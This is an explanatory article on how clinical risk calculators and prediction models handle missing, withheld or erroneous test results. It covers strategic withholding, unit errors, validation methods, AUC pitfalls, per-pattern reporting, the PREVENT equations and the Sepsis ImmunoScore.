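A calculator could tell users how much an answer would help before asking for it. Joren, Nagpal and colleagues built systems that do this in *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023). Users who share nothing get a general model fitted without the optional information, while those who share something get whichever model worked best for people like them. The system also removes questions that bring no reliable gain.

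One system predicts deaths in intensive care and makes age and HIV status optional. After a patient reports having HIV, the system estimates that giving an age of 30 or over would cut the error rate by 21.5 percentage points. For patients under 30, it estimates no gain from adding age, so it drops that option.

Across six clinical datasets, the more flexible versions of the system had the lowest error rates and usually asked for less data. On the sleep apnoea data, a conventional model that used everyone's age and sex had an error rate of 29.1%. Letting groups opt out of harmful questions reduced it only to 28.9%. Choosing among several models reduced it to 24.1%, so most of the benefit came from the extra models, not from giving users a choice. In one dataset, a group still did significantly worse than with the general model.

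Joren and colleagues warn against guessing the information that users decline to share. In one dataset, a wrong guess could raise the error rate by 4.6 points for the worst-affected group. Even a correct guess can harm users by assigning them to a personalized model that is worse for them than the general one.

The system handles only categories, such as age bands, and would need to be adapted for continuous laboratory values. The researchers did not test whether users understand the gains it displays. Data from people who chose to share may not represent those who declined, which matters if developers use those data to retrain the model.

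### When people hide results

Some users may want a particular answer, although the researchers assumed that they want an accurate one. A person applying for insurance might prefer a low risk estimate, and someone hoping for a transplant might prefer a high one.

Suppose the clinic lets patients enter their own test results on its website, and 100 of the 200 with a positive result leave the field blank to avoid a referral. The blanks now include the original 600 untested patients, of whom 36 have the disease, and 100 people with hidden positive results, of whom 50 have it. Their average risk is:

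(36 + 50) / 700 = 12.3%

A tool with a missing-test flag still assigns a 6% risk to everyone who leaves the result blank. It predicts 42 cases in this group, but there are 86. The tool does not refer these people, although their average risk is above the 10% referral threshold. Among the 100 who hid a result, the true risk is 50%.

Withholding negative results matters much less here. If 100 of the 200 patients with a negative result left the field blank, the average risk among all patients with a blank field would be 38/700 = 5.4%, close to the 6% shown.

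The clinic might notice the hidden positives without asking anyone, because the share of blank fields would rise from 60% to 70% and the share of entered results that are positive would fall from 50% to 33%. Retraining the tool would correct the average predicted risk for people with blank fields to 12.3%. But the clinic would then refer all of them, including the 600 who were not hiding a result and whose risk is still 6%.

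In *I Prefer Not To Say*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) start from the opposite concern, that people who withhold data for privacy should not be penalized for it. Their example is a health insurer with an optional fitness app. People who use fitness trackers tend to exercise more, so an insurer could infer that people who decline the app are less fit and charge them more. In their experiments, models without protection for non-sharers gave them predictions almost 20% worse than their basic data justified.

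Their rule forbids the model from drawing any conclusion from the refusal:

- **Result withheld:** the risk for everyone with the same basic data, Pr(Y | basic data)
- **Result shared:** the risk for people who shared that result, Pr(Y | basic data, result shared, its value)

In the original clinic, this rule would give a predicted risk of 14% for a blank, 50% for a positive result and 2% for a negative result. Leemann and colleagues prove that no rule meeting their privacy requirement has a lower average error, and that the rule never does worse on average than ignoring the optional data. The clinic's Brier score is 0.120 if the tool ignores the test, 0.092 under this rule and 0.088 with a flag, so by that measure protecting privacy makes the predictions only slightly worse. But the 600 untested patients get a prediction of 14% when their risk is 6%, even though their results are blank because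 their doctors didn't order the test, not because they were protecting their privacy.

The rule also leaves an incentive to hide a positive result, since 14% still looks better than 50%. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) aims to remove that incentive. It gives the example of American college applicants who take two admission tests and report only the better score. The college can't tell them from applicants who took only one test.

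They call a decision rule truthful if nobody can get a better decision by hiding something. If x is everything an applicant could report and x′ is the same record with some items removed, the rule f must satisfy:

f(x) ≥ f(x′)

where 1 is the decision the applicant wants and 0 is the other one. One of their methods is a logistic regression that scores every item as a positive number and allows no negative weights, so reporting another item can never lower the score.

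For a clinic patient who wants to avoid referral, the condition means that the clinic can't send people with blank fields home while it refers those with positive results. The best truthful rule is to refer everyone except those with a negative result. Counting an unnecessary referral as 1 unit of harm and a missed case as 9, as before, gives:

| Rule for blank fields | Positives who hide | Unnecessary referrals | Missed cases | Total harm |
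|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 100 | 40 | 460 |
| Send home | 100 | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| Refer | 0 | 664 | 4 | 700 |

If everyone is honest, sending people with blanks home is clearly better. The truthful rule becomes better once more than 60 of the 200 patients with a positive result would hide it, which is also when the average risk among people with blanks passes 10%.

This works for a yes-or-no decision but not for a displayed probability. To remove any advantage from hiding a result, the tool would have to show at least 50% for a blank field, which is far too high for patients whose risk is 6%. If everyone had been tested, the clinic could refuse an estimate to anyone who left the field blank, but that would be unfair when most people have no result to enter.

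### Wrong units, old results and impossible values

An entered value can be less informative than a missing one. In the NHS data, 19.3% of the people who gave a systolic blood pressure typed exactly 120. Some will have measured 120 or rounded to it, but others may have typed it because they remembered it as the textbook normal value. Another 8.4% of entries were below 50 or above 250.

Default settings can also be mistaken for answers. Nearly 10% of the original Heart Age users were apparently 20 years old, possibly because the form started at that age, and Neufingerl excluded them. The NHS tool recorded users as white if they left the ethnicity question blank. Defaults like these fill in missing values without leaving any sign in the stored data that the values were missing.

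Range checks catch some unit errors but not others. Mayer's PREVENT package accepts total cholesterol from 130 to 320 mg/dl or from 3.36 to 8.28 mmol/l, and because these ranges don't overlap, a value entered in the wrong unit fails the check. HbA1c must be between 4.5% and 15%, so the package also rejects an HbA1c of 9% entered as 75 mmol/mol.

Unit errors are harder to catch for urine albumin because the package accepts any value from 0.1 to 25,000 mg/g. Some laboratories report it in mg/mmol, and 1 mg/mmol is about 8.8 mg/g. If a user types a result of 30 mg/mmol into the mg/g field as 30, the package accepts it, although it is about a ninth of the true value. In the full equation for women, this error reduces the log-odds by 0.1646 × ln(8.8) = 0.36, which lowers the predicted odds of disease by about 30%.

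When a user enters an impossible value, the Australian calculator asks for another number, with a message such as "Please enter a number between 2 and 10.5". That gives the user a chance to notice if they used the wrong unit.

By default, Mayer's package instead discards an invalid optional value and uses whichever version of PREVENT fits the remaining inputs. If a doctor enters an HbA1c of 75 and no other optional result, the package drops the 75 and uses the base version, as it would if the test had not been done. People with an HbA1c of 9% or more were among those whose estimates changed most in the comparison by Wilson and colleagues, so a typing error like this can remove a result that would have changed the estimate substantially.

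The package normally prints a warning. When a hospital runs it on a whole table of patients, by default it records the problem and the chosen version in extra columns instead. Someone has to read those columns unless the hospital turns on a strict setting, which withholds the estimate until the optional value is valid.

Another approach moves an extreme value to the nearest permitted one, as *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* did. This is reasonable for a real measurement just outside the range, but for a unit error it can be worse than discarding the value. A cholesterol of 7 mmol/l entered as 7 mg/dl would become 130 mg/dl, turning a high result into a low one. An HbA1c of 75 mmol/mol entered as 75% would become 15%, far above the true 9%.

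Extreme values are common enough to need a rule for handling them. In *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, 6.8% of an American cohort had an extreme body mass index and 3.3% an extreme total cholesterol. Excluding these people hardly changed the overall results, but the score of a patient with an extreme value still depends on the rule.

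Old results are harder to detect because they are usually plausible. Neufingerl notes that the cholesterol and blood pressure values users recalled may not have been recent. Suppose a woman with diabetes enters last year's HbA1c of 9%, although treatment has since lowered it to 7%. In PREVENT's full version, each percentage point of HbA1c adds 0.13 to her log-odds, so the old value makes her predicted odds of disease about 30% too high.

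A tool can ask for the date of each test and ignore results older than a set limit. The Canadian kidney equations, for example, counted urine albumin only if it was measured within the previous year. But with a strict limit, a patient's score can change overnight because a result expires and the software switches equations, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

A more gradual method estimates the current result from the old one, using the formula for imputation with one observed input. If blood pressure averages 130, and readings two years apart have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, an old reading of 170 gives an estimate of 130 + 0.6 × 40 = 154 for the current value. Older readings correlate less with the current value, so the estimate moves closer to the average as the reading ages.

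### Chat assistants

In a conversation with a chat assistant, every result is optional. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* Records can supply numbers, units and dates that a user would forget. They also have the gaps described earlier, such as results held by another health system, and the user still decides which records to share.

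*Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which Google's health agent outperformed Gemini, the company's general assistant, on personal health tasks. However, 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps. That figure doesn't separately measure how the agent handles missing results.

An Oxford randomised study by Bean and colleagues suggests that the information users omit can matter as much as a model's medical knowledge. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the rest used any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the comparison group, and they often gave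 the chatbot incomplete information. Newer models are far stronger than the 2024 models tested, but they still can't use a test result that the user omits unless they ask for it.

Developers can test for this by giving an assistant the same case several times, with a result positive, negative or left out. The assistant should ask for the result when it could change the advice. If the user doesn't have it, the estimate should be the average of the other two, weighted by how likely each result is. If the clinic's doctors have made no decision about the person, this gives the clinic-wide average of 14%. An assistant that answers 2% has treated an unmentioned test as negative.

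## How to measure accuracy when inputs vary

Developers often summarize a tool's accuracy with a single AUC. When some inputs are optional, that figure combines patients with very different amounts of data, and it may not be right for any of them.

### How an overall AUC can exceed both of its parts

In the thousand-patient clinic, the model with a missing-test flag predicts a risk of 50% after a positive result, 2% after a negative one and 6% when the result is missing. Its AUC is 0.81 among tested patients and 0.50 among untested ones, but 0.82 among all patients combined.

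The AUC is the average score over all pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, where a pair scores 1 if the model ranks the two patients correctly, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The overall AUC also counts pairs of one tested and one untested patient, so it is not an average of the separate AUCs for tested and untested patients.

| Pairs | Number | Total score | Average (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
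| Both patients tested | 104 × 296 = 30,784 | 24,992 | 0.81 |
| Both untested | 36 × 564 = 20,304 | 10,152 | 0.50 |
| One tested, one untested | 69,312 | 63,456 | 0.92 |
| All pairs | 140 × 860 = 120,400 | 98,600 | 0.82 |

In 58% of pairs, one patient had the test and the other did not. The model ranks 92% of these mixed pairs correctly, because most consist of a diseased patient with a positive result, whose predicted risk is 50%, and a healthy patient who never had the test, whose predicted risk is 6%.

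Much of the tool's overall AUC comes from doctors' decisions about whom to test. A model whose only input was whether a doctor had ordered the test would have an AUC of 0.70. The overall AUC is still the right measure for ranking all 1,000 patients together, for example to decide whom to call in first. But it doesn't show that the tool can't distinguish between untested patients.

The AUC also barely changes when the risk for the untested group is wrong. Three of the four candidate risks for a blank field, 6%, 14% and 26%, lie between 2% and 50%, so they rank patients the same way and give the same AUC of 0.82. But they predict 36, 84 and 156 cases among the 600 untested patients, of whom 36 have the disease. The fourth candidate, 2%, predicts 12 cases and lowers the AUC only to 0.80.

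### Which validation methods match which tools

Tsvetanova and colleagues studied how researchers should handle missing results when developing and validating a model, depending on how the released tool will handle them. They simulated 50,000 patients for developing each model and another 50,000 for validating it. The models had two inputs, one of which was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. Values were missing by chance, because of the other input, because of the missing value itself, or because of an unrecorded factor that also affected the outcome. The reason could differ between development and validation.

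The researchers developed models using complete cases, mean imputation, regression imputation, multiple imputation with and without the outcome, and pattern submodels. They then validated each model with several methods and compared the results with the model's performance under each deployment rule.

| What the released tool does with a missing result | Validation methods that measured its performance correctly |
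|---|---|
| Gives no estimate | Complete data or multiple imputation with the outcome; complete cases and pattern submodels came close |
| Fills in the mean | Filling in the mean |
| Fills in a regression estimate | The same regression imputation; pattern submodels also worked |
| Uses multiple imputation without the outcome | The same multiple imputation |
| Switches to a pattern submodel | The same pattern submodels |

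The alternatives in the first and third rows worked when values were missing completely at random or at random. When values were missing not at random, no method of filling in or working around them was reliable for a tool that requires complete data. Multiple imputation with the outcome worked if missingness depended on the outcome but not on the missing value, and pattern submodels worked if missingness depended on the missing value but not on the outcome.

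Tsvetanova and colleagues measured bias as the difference from performance under the deployment rule, so a validation that used the same rule was unbiased by definition. The more informative finding is that other methods rarely produced the same performance estimate.

A validation study should treat missing results exactly as the released tool will. Hoogland, Barreveld and colleagues argued in *Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model to new patients* (2020) that researchers should validate models with methods that work for a single new patient. If the tool fills gaps with a stored imputer, researchers should validate it with that imputer. According to *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* by Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), refitting the imputer to the validation data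 gives a biased estimate of performance.

The validation rule applied regardless of how the developers had built the model. A hospital testing a published equation should therefore handle missing values the way its own software does, even if the developers handled them differently. For example, QRISK's developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits a tool for patients with complete data, but the released calculator fills in average values. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest developing and validating a separate model for each situation.

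They also tried the methods on 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in Manchester or Liverpool, 204 of whom died within 90 days. Most mismatches caused little bias here. However, validation by mean imputation was usually biased and unstable unless the developers had also used it, and tools with pattern submodels needed validation with those submodels. Before sharing the data, the registry had removed every variable missing for more than 20% of patients, and the researchers expect larger differences where more data are missing.

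### How much the wrong validation can overstate accuracy

*The estimation and use of predictions for the assessment of model performance* (Wood, Royston and White, 2015) distinguishes a model's ideal performance, when every input is available, from its pragmatic performance, when some are missing. The researchers based their simulations on data from 708 people with psychotic illness in a British trial. The model predicted which patients would have severe symptoms two years later, and about a quarter did. The researchers deleted the initial symptom score for 30% of patients, and up to two other measurements for some of them, depending on recorded characteristics such as age and sex.

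| Method of validation | AUC |
|---|---|
| All the data, before any deletion | 0.744 |
| Model built and tested on complete cases only | 0.789 |
| Gaps filled using the outcome, then predictions averaged | 0.752 to 0.754 |
| Gaps filled without the outcome, as for a new patient | 0.706 to 0.714 |
| Models that leave out the missing inputs | 0.727 to 0.728 |

The last two rows are estimates of pragmatic performance. Complete-case analysis overstated it by 0.06 to 0.08, and imputation using the outcome overstated it by 0.02 to 0.05.

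Accuracy measured only on patients with complete records is a misleading guide to accuracy in use, for two reasons. These patients may be easier to rank than others, and the tool has more information about them. A version of the simulation with a rarer outcome helps separate the two effects. When values were missing by chance, the complete-case AUC was 0.827 to 0.830, close to the 0.825 for the full data. When missingness depended on patients' characteristics, the complete-case AUC rose to 0.869. But even when values were missing by chance, the AUC in use was only 0.79 to 0.81, because the tool lacked some inputs.

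Imputing with the outcome overstates accuracy because the filled-in value contains a trace of the diagnosis that the tool is supposed to predict. In the clinic, for example, this gives a positive result to every untested patient with the disease and a negative one to the rest. Researchers who validated the flag model on these data would report the figures in the last row:

| Validation of the flag model | AUC | Share of cases referred at the 10% threshold |
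|---|---|---|
| As the clinic uses it | 0.82 | 71% |
| Tested patients only | 0.81 | 96% |
| Missing results filled in using the diagnosis | 0.93 | 97% |

Here, validation on complete cases slightly understates the AUC but greatly overstates the share of cases that the clinic would refer.

Multiple imputation that includes the outcome can still give a good estimate of ideal performance. When Wood and colleagues calculated the AUC in each imputed dataset and then averaged the AUCs, they got 0.742, almost the same as with the full data. It is a mistake to average each patient's predictions before calculating the AUC, or to present ideal performance as the accuracy patients will get in practice.

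The same care is necessary when researchers have only one dataset to develop and validate a model. They often use bootstrapping, in which they draw a random sample of patients from the dataset, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and build a model on it. They then calculate how much better that model does on the sample than on the full dataset. The average difference over many samples estimates how much overfitting inflates accuracy, and researchers subtract it from the measured accuracy of the model built on the full dataset.

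Mi and colleagues recommend drawing each sample before filling in any missing values, then fitting a new imputer within it. If researchers fill in the values first, the imputer uses information from patients who later serve as test cases. The breast cancer study of 3,532 patients that prompted their tutorial had imputed missing values before sampling.

### Reporting accuracy for each pattern

A developer can start by listing the combinations of missing results expected in use and the share of patients with each. A pilot version of the tool is the best source, because the results that website users lack may be very different from those missing in the development data. With hospital records, the list should describe each record as it stood when the tool would have run, because the finished record may contain results that arrived hours later.

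For each common pattern, the developer then reports discrimination, calibration and error rates at the threshold that doctors will use. For the clinic's flag model, the report would look like this:

| | Tested | Untested | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Predicted and observed cases | 104 and 104 | 36 and 36 | 140 and 140 |
| Sensitivity (share of cases referred) | 96% | 0% | 71% |
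| Specificity (share of healthy patients sent home) | 66% | 100% | 88% |

The model is perfectly calibrated for both patterns, but it misses every case among untested patients. A doctor could not tell this from the overall AUC or the overall sensitivity of 71%.

Separate figures for each pattern also let a hospital with a different mix of patterns estimate its own overall sensitivity. If only half the cases at another hospital were tested, and sensitivity within each pattern is the same there, the overall sensitivity is 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 0% = 48%. The hospital can't recalculate the overall AUC from the two separate AUCs, because they leave out pairs in which the case and the non-case have different patterns.

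Calibration also needs checking within groups of patients, because errors in different groups can cancel out. The clinic's model that omits the test gives everyone a 14% risk, so it correctly predicts 140 cases among 1,000 patients. But it predicts 56 cases among tested patients, who have 104, and 84 among untested patients, who have 36.

An average can also hide errors within one pattern of missing results. PREVENT's full version uses the same constant for everyone missing HbA1c, so its estimates could be right on average for that group but too low for those in it who have diabetes. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024), a guide to validation, recommends checking performance by country or region and by characteristics such as sex and ethnic group. Hong's team gave similar advice about PREVENT.

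### Hidden results and truly missing ones

Researchers can evaluate a tool on missing data in two ways. They can hide a known test result from the tool, or they can use patients who never had the test. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool, as in the clinic example.

| Risk given for a blank field | 400 tested patients with the result hidden (104 cases) | 600 patients who never had the test (36 cases) |
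|---|---|---|
| 6% (flag model) | Predicts 24 cases | Predicts 36 cases |
| 26% (imputation from tested patients) | Predicts 104 cases | Predicts 156 cases |

Imputation appears perfect if researchers hide results, and the flag model appears perfect if they use patients who never had the test.

Researchers can hide results and compare the predictions for the same patients with and without them, which shows how much accuracy the tool loses. This is also the right method for results that are pending or lost. Hiding results at random can reveal which missing inputs matter most, as Berkelmans and colleagues found when they deleted patients' ages. But hiding results can't show how well the tool works for patients whom doctors chose not to test.

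Only the outcomes of patients who truly lacked the result can show whether the tool's estimates are right under current testing habits, provided that doctors find the disease as reliably in untested patients as in tested ones. But if accuracy is lower in this group, researchers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the missing result and how much from differences between the patients. A full validation therefore needs both checks, reported separately.

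### How many patients each pattern needs

Too few patients can have a particular pattern to support any conclusion. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with 100 simulated validation studies of a covid-19 model constructed to be perfectly calibrated. Each study had 100 patients, of whom about 43 deteriorated. For predicted risks below 5%, the calibration curves showed observed risks from 0% to about 30% across the studies.

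A common rule of thumb requires at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it to estimate the C-statistic, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues treat these numbers only as a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the setting.

Suppose a validation study has 5,000 patients, and 3% of them (150) lack the same two results. If 6% of those patients have the disease, there are only nine cases. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give the following formula for the standard error of a C-statistic, where C is its expected value, N the number of patients and φ the share with the disease:

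SE = √{ C(1 − C) × [1 + (N/2 − 1)(1 − C)/(2 − C) + (N/2 − 1)C/(1 + C)] / [N²φ(1 − φ)] }

With C = 0.80, N = 150 and φ = 0.06, the standard error is √(7.40/1,269) = 0.076. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.80, from 0.65 to 0.95, so the tool could be mediocre or excellent for these patients.

The standard error of sensitivity s is √[s(1 − s)/number of cases]. Researchers can measure calibration by dividing observed cases by predicted cases. The logarithm of that ratio has a standard error of √[(1 − φ)/(Nφ)]. The table shows how precise each measure would be with 150 patients, and how many patients with this pattern are needed for a more useful interval.

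| Measure and expected value | 95% interval with 150 patients | Patients needed | Target interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-statistic, 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 | About 1,330 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Observed ÷ predicted cases, 1.0 | 0.53 to 1.88 | About 1,210 | 0.80 to 1.25 |
| Sensitivity, 80% | 54% to 100% | About 4,100 | 75% to 85% |

Whittle and colleagues suggest an interval no wider than 0.1 for sensitivity and similar measures. If only 3% of patients have the pattern, finding 4,100 of them would take a study of about 137,000 people. A smaller study can still be worth reporting if it gives the intervals.

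Missing data also increase the number of patients needed to develop a model. Martin and colleagues simulated models with ten inputs. A standard formula that assumes complete data gave a required sample size of 897 patients. With that many patients, the calibration slope, which is ideally 1, fell between 0.9 and 1.1 in 53% of simulations with complete data, but in fewer than 40% when 40% to 60% of patients lacked at least one input. In some cases, the researchers needed twice as many patients to match the results from complete data.

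As a rough correction, they suggest dividing the usual minimum by the share of patients with complete data. If 40% of patients lack an input, the minimum rises from 897 to 897/0.6 = 1,495. But the right increase varies, so they recommend simulating the planned study, including its missing results and the method for handling them. Even this calculation is for the model as a whole and does not guarantee enough patients with each pattern of missing results.

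### Checking patterns after release

After release, the hospital can compare how often each pattern of missing results occurs with how often it occurred in the validation study. If 3% of patients had a particular pattern during validation, about 30 of the next 1,000 should have it, and the number would rarely exceed 41 by chance. If 60 have it, the hospital has reason to investigate. It may find a change in test-ordering habits, a broken link to the laboratory or a new group of users.

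The hospital should then repeat the calibration check for each pattern as outcomes arrive, starting with patterns that have become more common. Patterns with old results may also need separate figures, because BEACON's scores fell as lactate results aged.

### When there are too many patterns

Ten optional inputs can produce 1,024 patterns of missing results, too many to validate separately. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that building a separate model for each pattern may also be impractical when data have many patterns. Checking many patterns also produces false alarms. If a developer checks 20 patterns with 95% confidence intervals, about one will appear miscalibrated by chance even if the tool is perfectly calibrated.

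Most possible patterns of missing inputs are rare or never occur. In the SUPPORT data that Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume used, ten measurements produced only 23 patterns. A developer can report accuracy separately for the common patterns and group the rest by the most important missing input. For the prostate calculator, the developer could separate users with and without a prostate volume, the most useful optional input, and combine patterns that differ only in family history.

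When a pattern of missing results is rare, researchers can test it by removing results from complete records, as long as they explain that this measures the effect of losing information, not the accuracy for patients who truly lack those results. The developer can also have the tool withhold estimates for untested patterns. With hundreds of inputs, researchers have to group some patterns, which may hide errors in small groups, but less than a single overall figure would.

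### What published studies report

Many studies don't provide even the basic information needed for such a validation. Recent reviews covered different diseases and counted in different ways, but all found gaps:

- *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in early diagnosis of mosquito-borne viral infections* (2026) found that 22 of 43 studies described no strategy for missing data or for unequal numbers of patients with and without the disease. Only four assessed calibration.
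- *Hypoglycaemia Risk Prediction Models for Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) found that only 17 of 45 models (38%) came with a description of how researchers had handled missing data. For four of those 17, the researchers had simply excluded incomplete records.
- *Are Machine Learning methods effective in detecting undiagnosed atrial fibrillation in primary care settings using electronic health records?* (2025) found a description in five of 16 studies (31%).
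- *Risk prediction models for sarcopenia in elderly people* (2025), on the loss of muscle with age, found no description for 29 of 70 models (41%). For another 30, researchers had excluded people with incomplete records.

Even a study that describes its imputation method in detail may not explain what the released tool does with a blank field. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, the developers of most existing models don't specify this or even consider it. The guide says outside researchers may then have to test several plausible methods without knowing which one a hospital's software will use.

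## What users and regulators are told

A user who leaves a field blank usually still gets an estimate and has to decide how much to trust it. To do that, they need to know which inputs the tool used, which were missing, and how the software handled the missing ones. They also need to know how accurate the tool is for patients missing the same inputs, how much the missing result could change the estimate, and whether to get the test.

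### A message for a patient with no test result

The thousand-patient clinic could show this message to a patient whose doctor decided against the test:

> Your estimated chance of having the disease is 6%. We have no test result for you, so this estimate comes from 600 patients whose doctors, like yours, decided not to order the test. Of those patients, 36 had the disease. The tool gives everyone in this group the same estimate, so it can't separate those who have the disease from those who don't. If you took the test, you would have about a 1 in 12 chance of a positive result. Your estimated risk would be 50% after a positive result and 2% after a negative one. We refer patients to a specialist when their risk is 10% or more, so the result could change what we do. Your doctor can help you decide whether to have the test. This estimate isn't reliable if you are waiting for a result or if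 no doctor has considered the test.

The clinic can calculate the 1 in 12 without testing anyone. It is the share of results that would have to be positive to produce the observed 6% risk, if a result means the same in tested and untested patients.

The message deliberately omits a confidence interval. With 36 cases among 600 patients, the 95% interval around the 6% estimate runs from about 4% to 8%. That interval describes uncertainty about the group's average risk. Printed next to the estimate, it would suggest that the patient's own risk is known quite precisely, even though one test could change it to 2% or 50%. A patient deciding whether to take the test needs to know those two figures.

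The last line of the message matters because the right estimate depends on why the field is blank:

| Why the result is missing | Estimated risk | Chance of a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor decided against the test | 6% | 8% |
| No doctor has considered the test | 14% | 25% |
| The result is pending or lost | 26% | 50% |
| The patient is withholding it | No reliable figure | Unknown |

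Only the 6% estimate falls below the referral threshold, so the clinic should ask why the test result is missing before it shows a number. It should also recheck the 6% estimate if the message leads doctors to test more people.

Some patients should be advised that the test isn't worth taking. For the average 50-year-old woman without diabetes in Krishnan and colleagues' example, a PREVENT calculator could show that a urine albumin test is very unlikely to bring her to the treatment threshold.

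### What PREVENT's users learn

The official PREVENT calculator gives no estimate when a required input is missing. When optional inputs are missing, the American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions* says that the calculator provides "a risk estimate using the required inputs only". This is clear for a patient who lacks all three optional inputs, but less clear for one who has an HbA1c result and no urine albumin. Read literally, it means the calculator ignores the HbA1c result. That is probably not the intention, because the same document says that additional equations can use the optional results when they are available.

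The association suggests that doctors explain the estimate as "X out of 100 people like you". Who counts as "like you" depends on which results the doctor entered. Based on Wilson and colleagues' averages, a doctor could tell a typical patient with an HbA1c of 9% or more that either 12 or 18 in 100 people like them will develop cardiovascular disease, depending on whether the estimate included the HbA1c. The patient couldn't tell from the wording whether it did.

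The calculator also converts the risk into a "PREVENT-Age" and ranks the patient's 30-year risk against people of the same age and sex. Both outputs are valid only for the base equations, which leave out the optional tests. A high HbA1c can therefore raise a patient's estimated risk but can't validly raise their PREVENT-Age. The American Heart Association's quick-start guide explains how to read all these outputs, but its explanations of the sample results don't mention which optional inputs were used.

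A user can see how much a missing optional result might change the estimate by entering a low value and then a high one. The calculator could do this automatically. The association warns against changing the inputs to see what a treatment would achieve, because the equations aren't intended to calculate that, but trying values for an unknown test is a different use.

MDCalc leaves the choice of equation to the user. Its instructions for *Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease EVENTs (PREVENT)* are to select the base model when no optional inputs are available, the matching model when one is, and the full model when all three are. They don't cover a patient with two. Mayer's software package would use the full model and its constant for the missing input, but a doctor following MDCalc's instructions might pick a model with one optional input and leave the other known result unused.

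MDCalc is more helpful than the official calculator when body mass index is outside the permitted range. Only the heart failure equation uses body mass index, and MDCalc withholds that estimate but still shows the others. According to the association's document, the official calculator gives no estimates at all in this case.

### A sepsis score that can fill in ten inputs

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the American company Prenosis, has much more detailed public documentation. It estimates whether a hospital patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the score in April 2024. The agency's public summary, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics has transcribed, describes 22 inputs, including vital signs and blood tests.

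Twelve of the 22 inputs are required, and the software gives no score without them. It can fill in the other ten using random forests that predict each one from the patient's other values. Some required inputs affect the score less than some optional ones. White blood cell count is required although it ranked last for its effect on the score, while the software can fill in bilirubin, which ranked sixth, and even the patient's age, which ranked ninth. Availability may explain some of this, because a laboratory normally reports the white cell count along with platelets, which ranked third.

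The sample screen groups the inputs by whether they raised or lowered the patient's risk, and shows when staff collected each one. A third group, "Parameters Unavailable at Result Time", lists albumin with the note "Was unavailable". A doctor can therefore see what was missing and how old the other results are. But the screen doesn't show what value the software used for albumin or whether a real result could have changed the patient's category.

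How much this matters depends on how many inputs are missing. The summary reports how many patients in each risk category had sepsis, according to the majority of three doctors who reviewed their records:

| Category and its official interpretation | No inputs filled in | One or two filled in | Three or more filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ("sepsis unlikely") | 2 of 78 (3%) | 6 of 155 (4%) | 1 of 77 (1%) |
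| Medium ("sepsis possible") | 12 of 73 (16%) | 18 of 133 (14%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| High ("sepsis likely") | 66 of 137 (48%) | 89 of 230 (39%) | 11 of 45 (24%) |
| Very high ("sepsis very likely") | 10 of 17 (59%) | 18 of 28 (64%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| All patients | 90 of 305 (30%) | 131 of 546 (24%) | 19 of 151 (13%) |

About half of patients rated "High" have sepsis when every test result is available, but only about a quarter do when three or more results are missing. The official interpretation of the category is "sepsis likely" in both cases.

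A "High" result was equally strong evidence of sepsis in both groups. It was 2.2 times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without it, whether no inputs were missing or three or more were. The difference comes from how common sepsis was in each group. Only 13% of patients with three or more missing inputs had sepsis, compared with 30% of those with none missing. Doctors had probably ordered fewer tests for patients who worried them less. Filling in the missing values discards that information, as it does in the thousand-patient clinic.

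Prenosis also ran the opposite test, hiding all ten optional inputs for the 305 patients with complete data and letting the software fill them in. The category changed for 83 patients and fell for 76 of them, including six who dropped from High to Low. Of the 90 patients with sepsis, 76 were in the High or Very high category with the real results, 66 with five inputs hidden, and 56 with all ten hidden.

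The categories tended to overstate the risk for patients who truly lacked several results and to understate it for patients whose results the company hid. A patient whose bilirubin result is still pending may be more like the second group, so a note that a value was unavailable can be a reason for more caution or less, depending on why it is missing. Hiding all ten inputs is an extreme case, though, because no patient in the study lacked more than seven.

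According to the summary, the score met its main criteria in both analyses. These require risk to rise from each category to the next, and the 95% confidence intervals not to overlap between Low and High or between Medium and Very high. They don't require a category to mean the same risk for every group, so a score can meet them even if "High" means a 48% risk for one group and 24% for another.

According to the summary's figures, the score also failed the overlap criterion when the company hid test results. When it hid all ten, the intervals for Medium (24% to 47%) and Very high (26% to 88%) overlapped. When it hid five, they still overlapped slightly. The Very high category had only 10 to 15 patients, so the failure may be due more to the small sample than to a poor score.

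### What the rules require

The FDA's order authorising the device (FDA, 2024) is legally binding for it and for similar sepsis software. The FDA lists "missing inputs" as a risk to health because they could lead to "delayed or ineffective treatment". Manufacturers must carry out a "Missing input analysis (e.g., feature imputation study)", and the labelling must describe the device's inputs and the situations in which it may perform worse than expected.

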